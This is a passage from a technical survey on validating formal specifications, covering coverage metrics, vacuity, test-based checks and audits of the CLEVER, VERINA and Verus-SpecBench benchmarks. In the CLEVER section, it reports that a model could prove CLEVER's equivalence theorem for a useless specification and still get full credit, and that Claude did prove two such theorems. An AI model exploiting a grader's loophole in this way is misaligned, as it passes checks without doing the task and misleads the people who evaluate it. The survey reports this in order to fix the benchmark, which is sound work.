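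| Circular queue, wrap bit | 5 | 60.08% | 8.3 s | 7.5 s |
| Circular queue, "full" signal | 2 | 100% | 1.6 s | 1.5 s |
| Circular queue, "empty" signal | 2 | 100% | 1.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Pipeline, output | 8 | 74.36% | 3.6 s | 7.4 s |

Measuring coverage took about as long as verification in most cases and about twice as long for the pipeline.

The smallest gap, 0.02% for the priority buffer, was the most serious. It concerned low-priority entries arriving when the buffer was empty. The engineers wrote a simple rule for this case, and it failed because the buffer had a bug. The much larger gap for the wrap bit, which records when a pointer has gone round the queue, did not reveal a bug. Three extra rules failed to close it. The engineers then looked at executions leading to the uncovered states and saw that no rule checked the bit when the queue stalled just as the write pointer wrapped around.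 Adding a rule for this case brought coverage to 100%.

The percentage was less useful than the list of uncovered states with a path to each one, just as a mutation score is less useful than the details behind it.

### Avoiding a separate check for every flip

The obvious way to compute coverage is to flip the signal in one state at a time and rerun the model checker after each flip, which would take a million runs for a model with a million states.

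Hoskote's algorithm instead works through the formula once, keeping track of which states each part applies to. For the overly strong rule G(big implies X reviewed) and the signal "reviewed", it works like this:

1. "Always" selects every reachable state: idle, big request, reviewed and paid.
2. "Big implies" keeps only the big-request state.
3. "Next" moves one step forward, to the reviewed state.
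4. The algorithm keeps this state as covered, because flipping "reviewed" there would make the requirement false.

The computation has the same order of complexity as model checking, but it works only for a restricted set of formulas, which excludes an "or" between two temporal requirements.

Chockler and colleagues' algorithm handles all of CTL by testing many flips together. It splits the states into two halves and ignores the signal's values in one half. If it can still prove the rule, no flip in that half can break the rule, so all the states there are uncovered. Otherwise, it splits that half again and reuses its earlier work.

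For Rule B and "paid", the first half might be the idle and paid states. Rule B holds whatever value "paid" has in those two states, so one partial check shows that neither is covered. The other half must be split again, which shows that the big-request state is covered and the reviewed state is not.

The halving method saves no work on four states, but it does on large models. With *n* states, the obvious method takes up to *n* times as much work as a single check, and the halving method takes about log *n* times as much on average. For a million states, that is roughly 20 times the work of a single check instead of up to a million times. The average is over random assignments of the signal's values, so a particular design could take longer.

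In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues add a switch that lets the model checker invert the signal once, at any moment. The model checker then searches for executions that break the rule. A state is covered if inverting the signal there leads to a violation. The switch needs only two extra Boolean variables, so the number of possible states grows at most fourfold.

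### Where the metrics disagree

The switch changes a signal on only one visit to a state, whereas the 1999 definition changes it on every visit. Chockler and colleagues call the first node coverage and the second structure coverage, and they prove that neither includes the other.

Suppose a warning light is always on. The rule "the light is on at some point" fails if the light is off on every visit to a state, but not if it is off on just one visit. Structure coverage, which changes the value on every visit, therefore counts the state as covered, while a metric that changes it on only one visit does not. The rule "the light never changes" gives the opposite result, because switching the light off once breaks it but keeping the light off permanently does not. Tree coverage allows the value to change on any selection of visits, so it includes both of the other metrics. Computing structure or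 tree coverage with a switch can double the number of variables, because the model checker has to store which state it is changing.

Signals that stay true for several steps cause more disagreement. Suppose a review takes two steps, so the refund model has two reviewed states in a row. Rule A requires a review eventually, and either state satisfies it. If "reviewed" is flipped in only one of them, the rule still holds, so both states count as uncovered even though the rule depends on the review.

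Hoskote noticed this problem with "until" and "eventually" rules. The algorithm avoids it by treating the first state that satisfies the requirement as covered. But coverage then depends on how the engineer words the rule, so equivalent formulas can have different coverage. Chockler and colleagues object that even the tautology "q implies q" covers every state where q is true. Hoskote regards the dependence on wording as an advantage, because the wording reflects what the engineer meant to check.

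Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman, in *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, propose flipping the signal throughout the whole block of states where it stays the same. They call this stuttering coverage. For the two-step review, the metrics give these results:

| Metric | Reviewed states that Rule A covers |
|---|---|
| Flip one state on every visit | neither |
| Flip one state on a single visit | neither |
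| Hoskote's algorithm | the first |
| Flip the whole block | both, as one block |

A coverage figure therefore means little unless the engineer knows which metric produced it.

Stuttering coverage is also meant to reduce false alarms. Ben-David and colleagues found that, after a decade of research, industrial model checkers still made only partial use of coverage checks. They thought the overwhelming number of uncovered changes was a bigger obstacle than computing time, because newer algorithms reuse much of the original verification. If many of these changes are harmless, engineers may start to ignore the whole list and miss the real gaps.

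Their solution relies on the observation that designers tend to change a signal only when they have a reason, so a value that has just changed is more likely to matter than one that has stayed the same. Their algorithms also report one gap at a time, since fixing it may remove others.

### How coverage relates to vacuity

Vacuity detection repeats the check after changing part of the rule, and coverage repeats it after changing part of the system. If the check still passes, that is a warning that the changed part had no effect on the result.

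In *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008) treat vacuity and coverage checks as mutations and study how mutations relate to each other. They use orders among mutations to improve specifications and to reason about circuits that must tolerate faults.

An order can save work. For example, suppose "paid" can take any value at any moment. This model includes the executions of all four changed agents in the first table. Rule A holds in the model, so one check shows that it holds for all four agents. Rule B fails in the model, so the engineer still has to find out which flips cause the failure.

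Coverage metrics can also use vacuity checks. Removing a step from a model only removes executions, so it can't break an LTL rule, which has to hold on every execution. A metric that counts a step as covered only if removing it makes the rule fail would therefore never count such a step. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi call this metric falsity coverage in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*. They add vacuity coverage, which checks whether the rule passes vacuously once the step is removed.

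In the refund example, this again separates Rule A from Rule B. If the agent never pays, Rule A still holds non-vacuously, but Rule B holds only vacuously, because "reviewed" no longer affects whether it holds. Counting both kinds of coverage, Rule B covers two of the four states for "paid", and Rule A still covers none. This coverage means that Rule B would have nothing to restrict without a payment in the model, not that it requires one.

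Vacuity coverage also allows testers' metrics for code to be adapted. A statement is covered if deleting it makes the rule pass vacuously. Chockler and colleagues avoid a separate run for each statement by adding a variable that selects one statement to skip and letting the model checker try every value.

### Coverage from the proof

Another approach is to leave the system unchanged and identify which parts of it the proof needed. Ghassabani and colleagues proposed coverage metrics of this kind in 2017.

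The proof of Rule B relies on four facts: the agent doesn't pay in the big-request state, the next state is always the reviewed state, "reviewed" is true there, and "big" is false in the payment state. It doesn't rely on whether the agent pays in any other state. The proof of Rule A never uses "paid", so proof-based coverage exposes the same gap as flipping.

If a proof does not use a fact, changing that fact leaves the proof valid, so every proof must use every fact that a flip shows to be covered. A proof can also use facts that no flip shows to be covered. With the two-step review, a proof of Rule A has to use at least one of the reviewed states, although the rule still holds when either one alone is flipped. Proof-based coverage can therefore be higher than flip-based coverage for the same rule, and which state it counts may depend on which proof the tool found. A proof that uses more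 facts than necessary raises proof-based coverage further.

The main advantage of proof-based coverage is that it mostly reuses results the tool has already computed during verification. Dafny's coverage analysis, for example, adds little time to most proofs because it reads the unsatisfiable cores that the solver returns.

Chockler and colleagues describe an early version of the idea in FormalCheck, a commercial model checker that tracked which variables, and which values of variables, the check never used. The industry paper *Coverage models for formal verification* presents four coverage models for chip designs. It argues that tools should provide these measurements, because ordinary users can't be expected to extract them from a proof engine themselves.

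### Behaviour that the model leaves out

All these metrics count parts of the model, so 100% coverage means only that the rules constrain everything in the model. In Hoskote's pipeline, for example, the engineers reduced the data to a single bit to make verification manageable, then added rules until coverage reached 100%. Those rules checked whether data moved through the pipeline correctly, but the model did not include any transformations of the data, so a mistake in one would not have lowered the coverage figure.

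The refund model has a similar limit, because it includes big requests but has no state for small ones. Suppose the real agent also pays small refunds without a review. A customer could then split one big claim into ten small ones and avoid the review. Coverage can't reveal this gap, nor can it reveal that Rule C, which allows payment only after a big request, would forbid every legitimate small refund.

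## Testing a specification on concrete inputs and outputs

Coverage metrics compare rules with a model, so they can't show that the refund model leaves out small requests. A concrete case can reveal the omission, because someone at the company can look at it and decide whether the agent should be allowed to behave that way.

For example, an engineer could write down the execution "idle, big request, paid, reviewed, then idle forever" and label it "reject". Rule A accepts this execution, so the rule is too weak. This test requires only the rule, the execution and the label, not a program or model.

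She could also write down ten small payments made without a review. The company would accept these if ten customers had each asked for a small refund, but not if one customer had split a big claim into ten. Both cases have the same description in terms of "big", "reviewed" and "paid", so no rule that uses only those terms can accept one and reject the other. The engineer now knows that she needs another fact, such as which claim each payment belongs to.

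For a contract, a case is an input, often with an output. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds, which they illustrate with the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, or returning −1 if it is absent:

| Kind of case | Example | Faulty contract that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Precondition requires each number to be larger than the last |
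| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | Precondition checks only the array's length |
| Right output | −1 when searching the first array for 24 | Postcondition allows only positions in the array |
| Wrong output | 3 when searching the first array for 20 | Postcondition allows any position that holds a 20 |

If only the user can say whether a specification is correct, as Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization*, then the labels have to come from the user. Concrete cases make that judgment easier, because someone who can't read formal logic can still see that sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3].

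### Proving the verdict on each case

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tests Dafny postconditions without running them. For an input i with a right output o, the tool replaces the method's body with code that simply assigns these values. It then asks Dafny to prove the postcondition φ:

{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

If the proof succeeds, the postcondition accepts the right output. The tool then replaces o with a wrong output and tries the proof again, which should now fail. It tries up to five wrong outputs per test. The completeness score is the share of wrong outputs for which the proof fails.

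One method in the experiment returns the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], a correct output is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats. This rejects [6] but accepts incomplete outputs such as [4], [5] and the empty list. The postcondition scored 0.6. It can be fixed by requiring that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

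This specification was one of 153 that people had labelled by hand, and its label was "strong". The tool could check 64 of the 153. Its scores mostly agreed with the labels, but at least three "strong" specifications were too weak. Three others failed on an output that was supposed to be right because the test itself was wrong; in one case, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

As in mutation testing, a failed proof may only mean that the verifier could not decide, which could hide a gap in the specification. Lahiri therefore tests wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved all the right ones. The proofs differ in a single value, so if Dafny then fails to prove a wrong output, that is strong evidence that the specification rejects it.

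A verifier can also test whether a contract forces the right result. The engineer writes short code that calls the method and asserts the expected output. Since the verifier uses only the contract to reason about the call, it can prove the assertion only if the contract excludes every other output. If the verifier can't decide whether the assertion holds, this test raises a false alarm instead of hiding a gap.

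These proofs take work, because even for [3, 1, 2], somebody has to prove that [1, 2, 3] is its only sorted arrangement. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) had AI agents write the tests and proofs for an agent-written library of verified textbook algorithms. They found gaps in the specifications of eight algorithms. The specifications of the other 44 seemed precise enough, although such small tests could have missed gaps.

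One of the gaps was in a hash table, where the insert method returns false if the table is full. The contract covered successful insertions and guaranteed that a failed one changes nothing, but it did not limit when an insertion may fail. A method that always returned false would have satisfied the contract. The test inserted a key into an empty table, and the verifier could not prove that the insertion succeeded.

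### Searching for wrong outputs at random

Proofs of this kind take much more work in Lean, a proof assistant with a richer logic than Dafny's, because automatic solvers can handle fewer of them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026) reports that a budget for dozens of such tests in Dafny is enough for only three or four in Lean.

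Feng and colleagues therefore use property-based testing in LeetProof, their system for turning a task described in English into a specification, a program and a proof. A language model drafts the specification along with about ten test cases, each with an input i and an expected output o. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, and a language model reviews it. LeetProof then runs three checks on each test case:

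1. The precondition accepts the input: pre(i).
2. The postcondition accepts the expected output: post(i, o).
3. The postcondition rejects every other output: for all o′ ≠ o, not post(i, o′).

For each check, a Lean library called Plausible looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the language model revises the specification or the test case. All of this happens before LeetProof writes any program.

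The first section's draft specification for sorted and rotated arrays shows how the checks work. Its precondition requires more than one element, and its postcondition is "result = true implies P", where P means "the array is sorted and rotated". One test case has the input [1, 2, 3] and the expected output true.

The input has three elements, so the precondition accepts it. The postcondition accepts true, because P holds for [1, 2, 3]. It also accepts false, the only other output, because the implication holds whenever "result = true" does not. The third check therefore fails, and the counterexample shows that a program could always return false and still meet the specification.

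The table compares the draft with the repaired postcondition:

| Is P true? | Result | "result = true implies P" | "result = true if and only if P" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | true | accepts | accepts |
| yes | false | **accepts** | rejects |
| no | true | rejects | rejects |
| no | false | accepts | accepts |

The two versions differ only when P is true, so a test case whose expected output is false would not have exposed the fault. The draft's precondition is also wrong, because it excludes arrays with fewer than two elements. A test case with an empty array would expose this error, but the input [1, 2, 3] can't.

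A Boolean result has only one alternative, but a number or a list has infinitely many, so LeetProof has to sample. It tries random outputs first and then small changes to the expected output, which depend on its type:

- **Boolean:** flip it.
- **Number:** add or subtract a small amount, or change the sign of an integer.
- **Pair:** change one component, or swap the two if they have the same type.
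- **List, array or string:** change, delete or insert an element.

Making small changes to a correct output is a good way to test a specification, because the wrong outputs that a faulty specification accepts often resemble right ones. One task in CLEVER, a benchmark of Lean specifications, is to write a number in binary with "db" at both ends, so 0 becomes "db0db". The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so "/", which comes just before "0" in character order, also counts as zero, and the specification accepts "db/db". Changing one character of the right answer quickly finds this fault, but testing random strings rarely would, because they almost never start and end with "db".

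### Defects in published specifications

Feng and colleagues also ran the three checks on the reference specifications in CLEVER and VERINA, another Lean benchmark. According to *Verina* (2025), people had already inspected and revised every VERINA sample, and each specification had passed a test suite with positive and negative cases.

| | VERINA | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in the benchmark | 189 | 161 |
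| Problems found by random testing | 13 | 18 |
| Problems found in total | 16 | 18 |
| Postconditions that were too weak | 12 | 16 |

Random testing found the 13 problems in VERINA in nine minutes. Feng and colleagues also used an AI prover to compare the reference specifications with ones LeetProof wrote. This took about eight hours and brought the total to 16.

The rate for CLEVER is higher than the table suggests. Feng explains that only 104 of its specifications could be converted into a testable form, so the 18 problems are 17% of those tested. One of the 18 was in a reference program, not a specification. The program computed a running maximum starting from 0, which gives the wrong answer if the list begins with a negative number.

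The specification for one VERINA task looks complete but leaves a gap. The program must return the last position of an element in a sorted array, or −1 if the element is absent. The postcondition has one clause for results of 0 or more and another for −1. Neither clause applies to −2, so the postcondition accepts −2 for every input.

The specification also accepts a result of 0 when the array is empty and the element is 0, because Lean's array lookup returns 0 by default for a position outside the array. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's length fixes both problems.

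VERINA's own negative cases evidently did not include these outputs. A random search can find mistakes that nobody thought to include in a fixed list.

### Why some errors escaped

LeetProof's own specifications for 188 VERINA problems included seven errors that the language-model reviewer had missed. Random testing caught two of them.

Three of the remaining five were too strong in edge cases. One mistake was to apply a limit on the input to the output as well. To detect this, LeetProof would have needed a test case whose correct output broke that limit, but it generated none. LeetProof can produce many wrong outputs by changing a correct one, but it needs another source, such as a trusted program, for new correct outputs. Feng and colleagues used reference programs for this where the benchmarks provided them, but a new task usually has none.

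In the other two errors, the specification added an unstated requirement, such as a rule for breaking ties, that left only one acceptable answer. Feng and colleagues attribute these errors to a preference for deterministic specifications. The third check may encourage this preference, because it flags a correct specification that leaves ties open and passes one that adds an unnecessary rule.

### Test cases written by language models

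The results of these methods depend on the test cases. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked language models to write test cases directly from English requirements. The specifications were in Alloy, a language for describing how objects relate to each other. An Alloy test case is a small, complete example that the specification should accept or reject.

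For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", GPT-5 wrote two examples. In the first, a student is enrolled, and the specification should accept it. In the second, a professor who is not a student is enrolled, and the specification should reject it. The most common wrong answer from human students, "no professor is enrolled", gives the right verdict on both examples. It is wrong because a professor can also be a student, so exposing the error requires an example in which someone who is both is enrolled.

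Cunha and Macedo tested GPT-5's cases on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted:

| Cases per requirement | Average share of wrong specifications missed |
|---|---|
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 38.1% |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | 17.0% |
| 3 positive, 3 negative | 9.9% |
| 4 positive, 4 negative | 7.5% |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 6.4% |

These figures cover only the 34 to 41 requirements, out of 43, for which all of GPT-5's cases were valid, so they may leave out the hardest ones. With ten cases per requirement, the tests caught every wrong specification for only 5 of 35 requirements.

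When the prompt included several examples, about 96% of GPT-5's cases were valid. Most of the mistakes involved a few ambiguous requirements. Over three runs, 14 cases disagreed with the reference specification, and nine of these concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, as many students had, but in the reference specification it means professors who teach a course together.

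GPT-5 made this mistake in all three runs, so generating more test cases would probably not expose it. If the same language model also wrote the specification, the specification and the test cases could contain the same misreading, and the tests would pass.

Test cases written by other people reduce this risk. Agarwal and colleagues use "hacks", inputs that programming contestants wrote to break each other's solutions. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the contests' official tests had missed.

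Another option is to ask the user about the ambiguity. "Remove duplicates" could turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. The TiCoder system looks for inputs like this one, where candidate programs give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. Lahiri reports a study with 15 professional developers in which TiCoder raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

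Passing a good set of tests still leaves some doubt about whether a specification is correct. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, input-output tests rejected 23.6% of the verified programs and contracts, but the verifier could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of those that passed.

### When several answers are right

LeetProof's third check assumes that each input has exactly one right output. If the task is to find the elements that two arrays share, both [4, 5] and [5, 4] may be right. The check would then flag a correct specification as too weak.

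Lahiri's score is the share of changed outputs that the specification rejects, so a specification that accepts one gets a lower score instead of failing outright. But if some of the changed outputs are also correct, even a perfect specification scores below 1. When a score is below 1, someone has to check the accepted outputs to find out whether the specification has a gap.

When an input has only a few correct outputs, a test can list them all. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching [3, 2, 1, 3] for a 3, where positions 0 and 3 are both correct. To pass the test, Dafny must prove from the contract that the result is 0 or 3. The test fails if the contract also accepts −2.

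Another test adds assertions that Dafny should not be able to prove, such as "the result is 0". If Dafny proves that assertion, the contract is too strong because it requires the first position. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract with this flaw, and it passed the ordinary tests.

Listing the accepted outputs becomes impractical when there are many. Feng suggests letting the user define which outputs count as equivalent, then searching for two accepted outputs that aren't equivalent. In the shared-elements example, the user could say that order doesn't matter. The search would then ignore [5, 4] but still report [4].

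### When the specification cannot run

Random testing has to evaluate the specification on each case, but many specifications are not executable. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, uses logical formulas that are normally only for proofs. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles such formulas into ordinary Rust functions to run their tests.

Formulas with "there exists" are harder to test. To show that such a formula is false, a tool has to rule out every possible value, and it can't try them all if there are infinitely many. LeetProof looks for a limit elsewhere in the formula, such as "i is less than the length of the array". If it can prove that the limit applies, it tries every value within that limit.

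Proof-based testing doesn't need an executable specification, but concrete values can make the proofs awkward. Lahiri points out that the verifier has to consider every possible divisor up to 96 to prove that 97 is prime. A recursive definition that counts the elements of an array has to be unfolded once per element.

Rule A is a liveness property, so no finite record of the refund agent's behaviour can violate it. A test case that should violate Rule A therefore has to be an infinite execution, such as "idle, big request, then idle forever". An engineer can write this as a finite beginning followed by a loop, and a tool can evaluate the rule on it.

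## How often written specifications turn out too weak

Using random tests, Feng and colleagues found 18 problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of Lean specifications. A later audit found faults in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, which were meant to be the correct answers for grading language models.

### An audit of human-written specifications

CLEVER takes its tasks from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises. Each task has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. A language model has to write its own specification from the description, then prove it equivalent to the reference.

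Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave these tasks to three AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove equivalence had to report whether it had failed to find a proof, both specifications were reasonable readings of the description, or one of them was wrong. It had to support any claim of error with an argument, typically a counterexample. Over three runs, Claude found faults in 80 references. Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them.

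One more task had a sound reference but a faulty helper function, which makes 81 flawed tasks. The list was compiled without the verdicts of GPT-5.4 and Kimi, but at least one of the two blamed the reference in 77 of the 81. The list omits any fault that Claude missed in all three runs, so the count of 80 flawed references may be too low.

The audit sorts the faults into twelve types. Five references have two faults each, so the counts add up to 85.

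| Fault | References | An example | Effect of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Asks for the smallest prime instead of the largest | Too weak and too strong |
| "And" confused with "implies" | 15 | No output is acceptable when a modulus is 0 | Contradictory |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A program that always returns −1 passes | Too weak |
| Missing requirement | 8 | A program may drop duplicates | Too weak |
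| Rule that also covers invalid inputs | 7 | Malformed input has no acceptable output | Contradictory |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Any output passes for an empty string | Too weak |
| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | A negative result turns into 0 | Too weak and too strong |
| Reading outside a list | 4 | The output may contain invented elements | Too weak |
| Mixed-up types | 3 | A list would need a negative length | Contradictory |
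| "Or" that is too easy to satisfy | 3 | The demand for the longest element has no effect | Too weak |
| "There exists" that is always true | 2 | An empty list passes | Too weak |
| Extra restriction | 2 | The tolerance is too tight for a rounded answer | Too strong |

More than half of the faulty references, 48 of the 80, contain a mistake in the use of Lean itself. Missing brackets are a good example. Suppose an author wants to say that the output has the right length and that, if i is a valid position, element i is right. Lean groups "and" before "implies", so without brackets it reads:

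(right length and valid position) implies right element

An output of the wrong length makes the left side false, so the whole condition is true and the output passes.

Confusing "and" with "implies" can make a specification too strong or too weak. In the modulus example, the author wrote "the modulus is positive *and* the result is right". The modulus is an input, so when it is 0, every output fails. In another task, the output should contain only binary digits, but the author wrote that if it does, the rest of the rule must hold. An output containing any other character therefore satisfies the specification.

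The audit doesn't label each reference as too weak or too strong, but its one-line summaries allow a rough count. About 30 of the 80 omit a requirement or contain one that never takes effect. About 20 accept no output for some inputs. Most of the rest describe a different task, so they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. By this count, nearly a fifth of CLEVER's references are simply too weak, and about a third accept some wrong output.

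These faults may have gone unnoticed because few people had tried to use the references. According to Sosso and colleagues, CLEVER contains Lean programs for 43 of its tasks and complete correctness proofs for only four. CLEVER also required the references to be non-executable, so nobody could run them on examples. Feng and colleagues found proportionally fewer problems in VERINA, whose specifications had passed a test suite. Both benchmarks consist of small textbook-style exercises, so these results are weak evidence about specifications for large systems. IBM's figure of 20% trivially valid formulas in first runs came from real chip designs, but it includes only passes that a tool can recognize as trivial.

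### Why proofs revealed only half of the faults

The agents also had to write a program for each reference specification and prove that the program satisfied it. One might expect a faulty specification to cause trouble at this point, but often it didn't:

| Agent | Flawed tasks where it blamed the reference | Flawed tasks where its proof succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 of 81 | 34 of 81 |
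| GPT-5.4 | 41 of 81 | 33 of 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39 of 81 | 24 of 81 |

An agent can see the specification while it writes the program. If the specification asks for the smallest prime, the agent can write a program that returns it, and the proof succeeds.

A specification that is too weak causes even less trouble, because a correct program still satisfies it. Sosso and colleagues identified the four types of fault that most clearly weaken a specification: missing requirements, missing edge cases, and two kinds of condition that are too easy to satisfy, those with "or" and those with "there exists". Claude completed the proof for 13 of the 17 tasks with these faults and for 21 of the other 64. A reference that is contradictory for even one input blocks every proof, so an agent is much more likely to notice it.

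Comparing two specifications works better because a second author is unlikely to leave out the same requirement. When the two differ on an output, the agent can check that output against the English description. No agent proved a sound specification equivalent to a faulty reference. Seven equivalence proofs did succeed in flawed tasks. In three, the agent's specification repeated the reference's mistake, and in two it reused the faulty helper function. The other two proofs exploited a weakness in the equivalence theorem.

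### How two impossible specifications count as equivalent

CLEVER's theorem compares specifications P and Q through the programs that satisfy them:

for every program f: (P(f, x) for every input x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for every input x)

If P is the faulty reference "the modulus is positive and the result is right", then P is false for a modulus of 0 whatever the program returns. No program satisfies P for every input, so the left side is false for every f.

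Now let Q be "the modulus is positive and the result is 7". This specification is useless, but it also fails for a modulus of 0, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every f and the theorem holds. A language model could prove the theorem and get full credit for Q.

Claude proved two theorems of this kind during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input. P and Q would still agree when the modulus is 0 but not when it is 5, so the proof would fail. Another remedy is to require, for each specification, a program that provably satisfies it, which would show that neither is impossible to satisfy.

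### What the agents wrote for the same tasks

In the same audit, Claude wrote a "valid" specification, defined as a reasonable reading of the description, for 159 of the 161 tasks (98.8%), compared with 93.2% for GPT-5.4 and 87.0% for Kimi. But Claude could prove its specification equivalent to the reference in only 67 tasks.

Faulty references account for most of the gap. In 13 more tasks the reference was sound, but none of Claude's specifications matched it because the description was ambiguous. For example, some descriptions don't specify whether the elements a program selects from a list must stay in their original order. Claude tended to choose the stricter reading. In its first run, 15 of its 22 mismatched specifications were stronger than the reference and one was weaker. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with 4 stronger and 12 weaker.

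The 98.8% figure is generous because it counts a task if at least one of up to three runs produced a valid specification, and because another instance of the agent that wrote the specification judged whether it was valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work for obvious errors, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the findings about the benchmark. Claude also sometimes found a fault in one of its specifications while trying to prove a program correct, after the comparison with the reference had missed it.

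Claude's mistakes differed from the human authors' mistakes. It rarely misused Lean. In the first run, ten of its specifications had faults, most often a missing requirement. Sosso and colleagues then gave it example inputs and outputs, along with guidelines on edge cases and on when to impose a constraint, and the number of faulty specifications fell to two. Missing requirements returned when they asked Claude for several different readings of each task.

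### Harder tasks and hidden tests

Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, has 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each task, an agent reads the problem statement and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, the Rust verifier. It can run the verifier and try its draft on three sample cases, all of which the specification should accept. It gets $2.50 of computing and 75 minutes per task.

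The final grade depends on hidden tests. An average task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs, many of them from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs. An agent solves a task only if its specification classifies every test correctly. The last four columns show the average share of tests of each kind that the specifications passed.

| Language model | Tasks solved | Valid inputs accepted | Invalid inputs rejected | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
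|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 92.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 91.0% | 82.6% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 70.5% | 67.1% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 35.0% | 32.9% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 29.7% | 28.8% |

A specification that doesn't compile fails all four kinds of test, which is much of the reason the bottom three rows score low. Differences within a row are more useful for finding weak specifications. The clearest is in the row for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose specifications accepted 88% of right outputs but rejected only 77% of wrong ones.

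Testing only with valid inputs and correct outputs would have missed these weak specifications, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have been credited with solving 76.6% of the tasks. For almost a fifth of the tasks, its specification accepted everything it should have but also something it shouldn't have.

In one of those tasks, a program must group all the whole numbers in a range into pairs, so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers are not both even. For the range 3 to 6, this accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

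Another task gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle as close to a square as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function for comparing two rectangles but never used it, so its postcondition accepted any rectangle. Kimi K2.6's postcondition required only two pairs of equal numbers, so it accepted sides of 12, 12, 1 and 1 when the list contained no stick of length 12. It also accepted four sides of length −1.

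Accepting invalid inputs can instead make the contract as a whole too strong. In one problem, the task is to find a point shared by all but one of the given rectangles, and such a point is guaranteed to exist. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this guarantee out of the precondition. Their contracts therefore require an answer even when the rectangles lie far apart and no such point exists, so no program can satisfy them. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless count this as a specification that accepts too much.

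The language models could often write a correct program for a problem even when their specification of it was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had Python programs from GPT-5.3-Codex for 187 of the tasks where its specification failed, and 153 of those programs passed the tests. The model's results also varied across three runs, in which it solved 75.6% of the tasks at least once but only 34.8% every time.

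### Language models as judges

A project without hidden tests might use a language model to review its specifications. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.3-Codex, which judged 527 of its own specifications that compiled. For each one, they gave it the problem statement, a few test cases and the specification.

| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
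| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 of the 191 faulty specifications (about 26%). Its review still reduced the share of faulty specifications from 36% overall to 14% among those it accepted, but that is a high error rate for something a verifier will use as the definition of correct behaviour. The judge also rejected 26 specifications that had passed the tests, and some of these may have real faults that the tests missed.

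The agents in the CLEVER audit found faults more reliably than GPT-5.3-Codex did, although the two results aren't directly comparable. Those agents had a second specification to compare with the first and a proof assistant to test their arguments. GPT-5.3-Codex had neither, and it was reviewing its own work, so it may have misread a problem in the same way twice. LeetProof's language-model reviewer also missed seven errors in that system's own specifications.

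Even with better tools, a judge can mistake an unusual reading for an error. GPT-5.4 marked the reference as faulty in eight tasks where it was sound according to Claude's merged verdict. Five of the eight were among the 13 tasks whose descriptions allow more than one reading.

### Grading by small proofs

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded specifications written in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Six language models wrote specifications for HumanEval's 164 exercises, using each exercise's English description and a correct Python program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepts the right outputs for that exercise's test cases, of which there were 756 on average. If it succeeded on all of them, it moved on to ten wrong outputs. Proving that the specification accepts any of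 these would show that the specification is too weak.

| Author | Compiled | Proved on the first right output | Proved on all right outputs | Then proved too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 74 | 24 | 0 |
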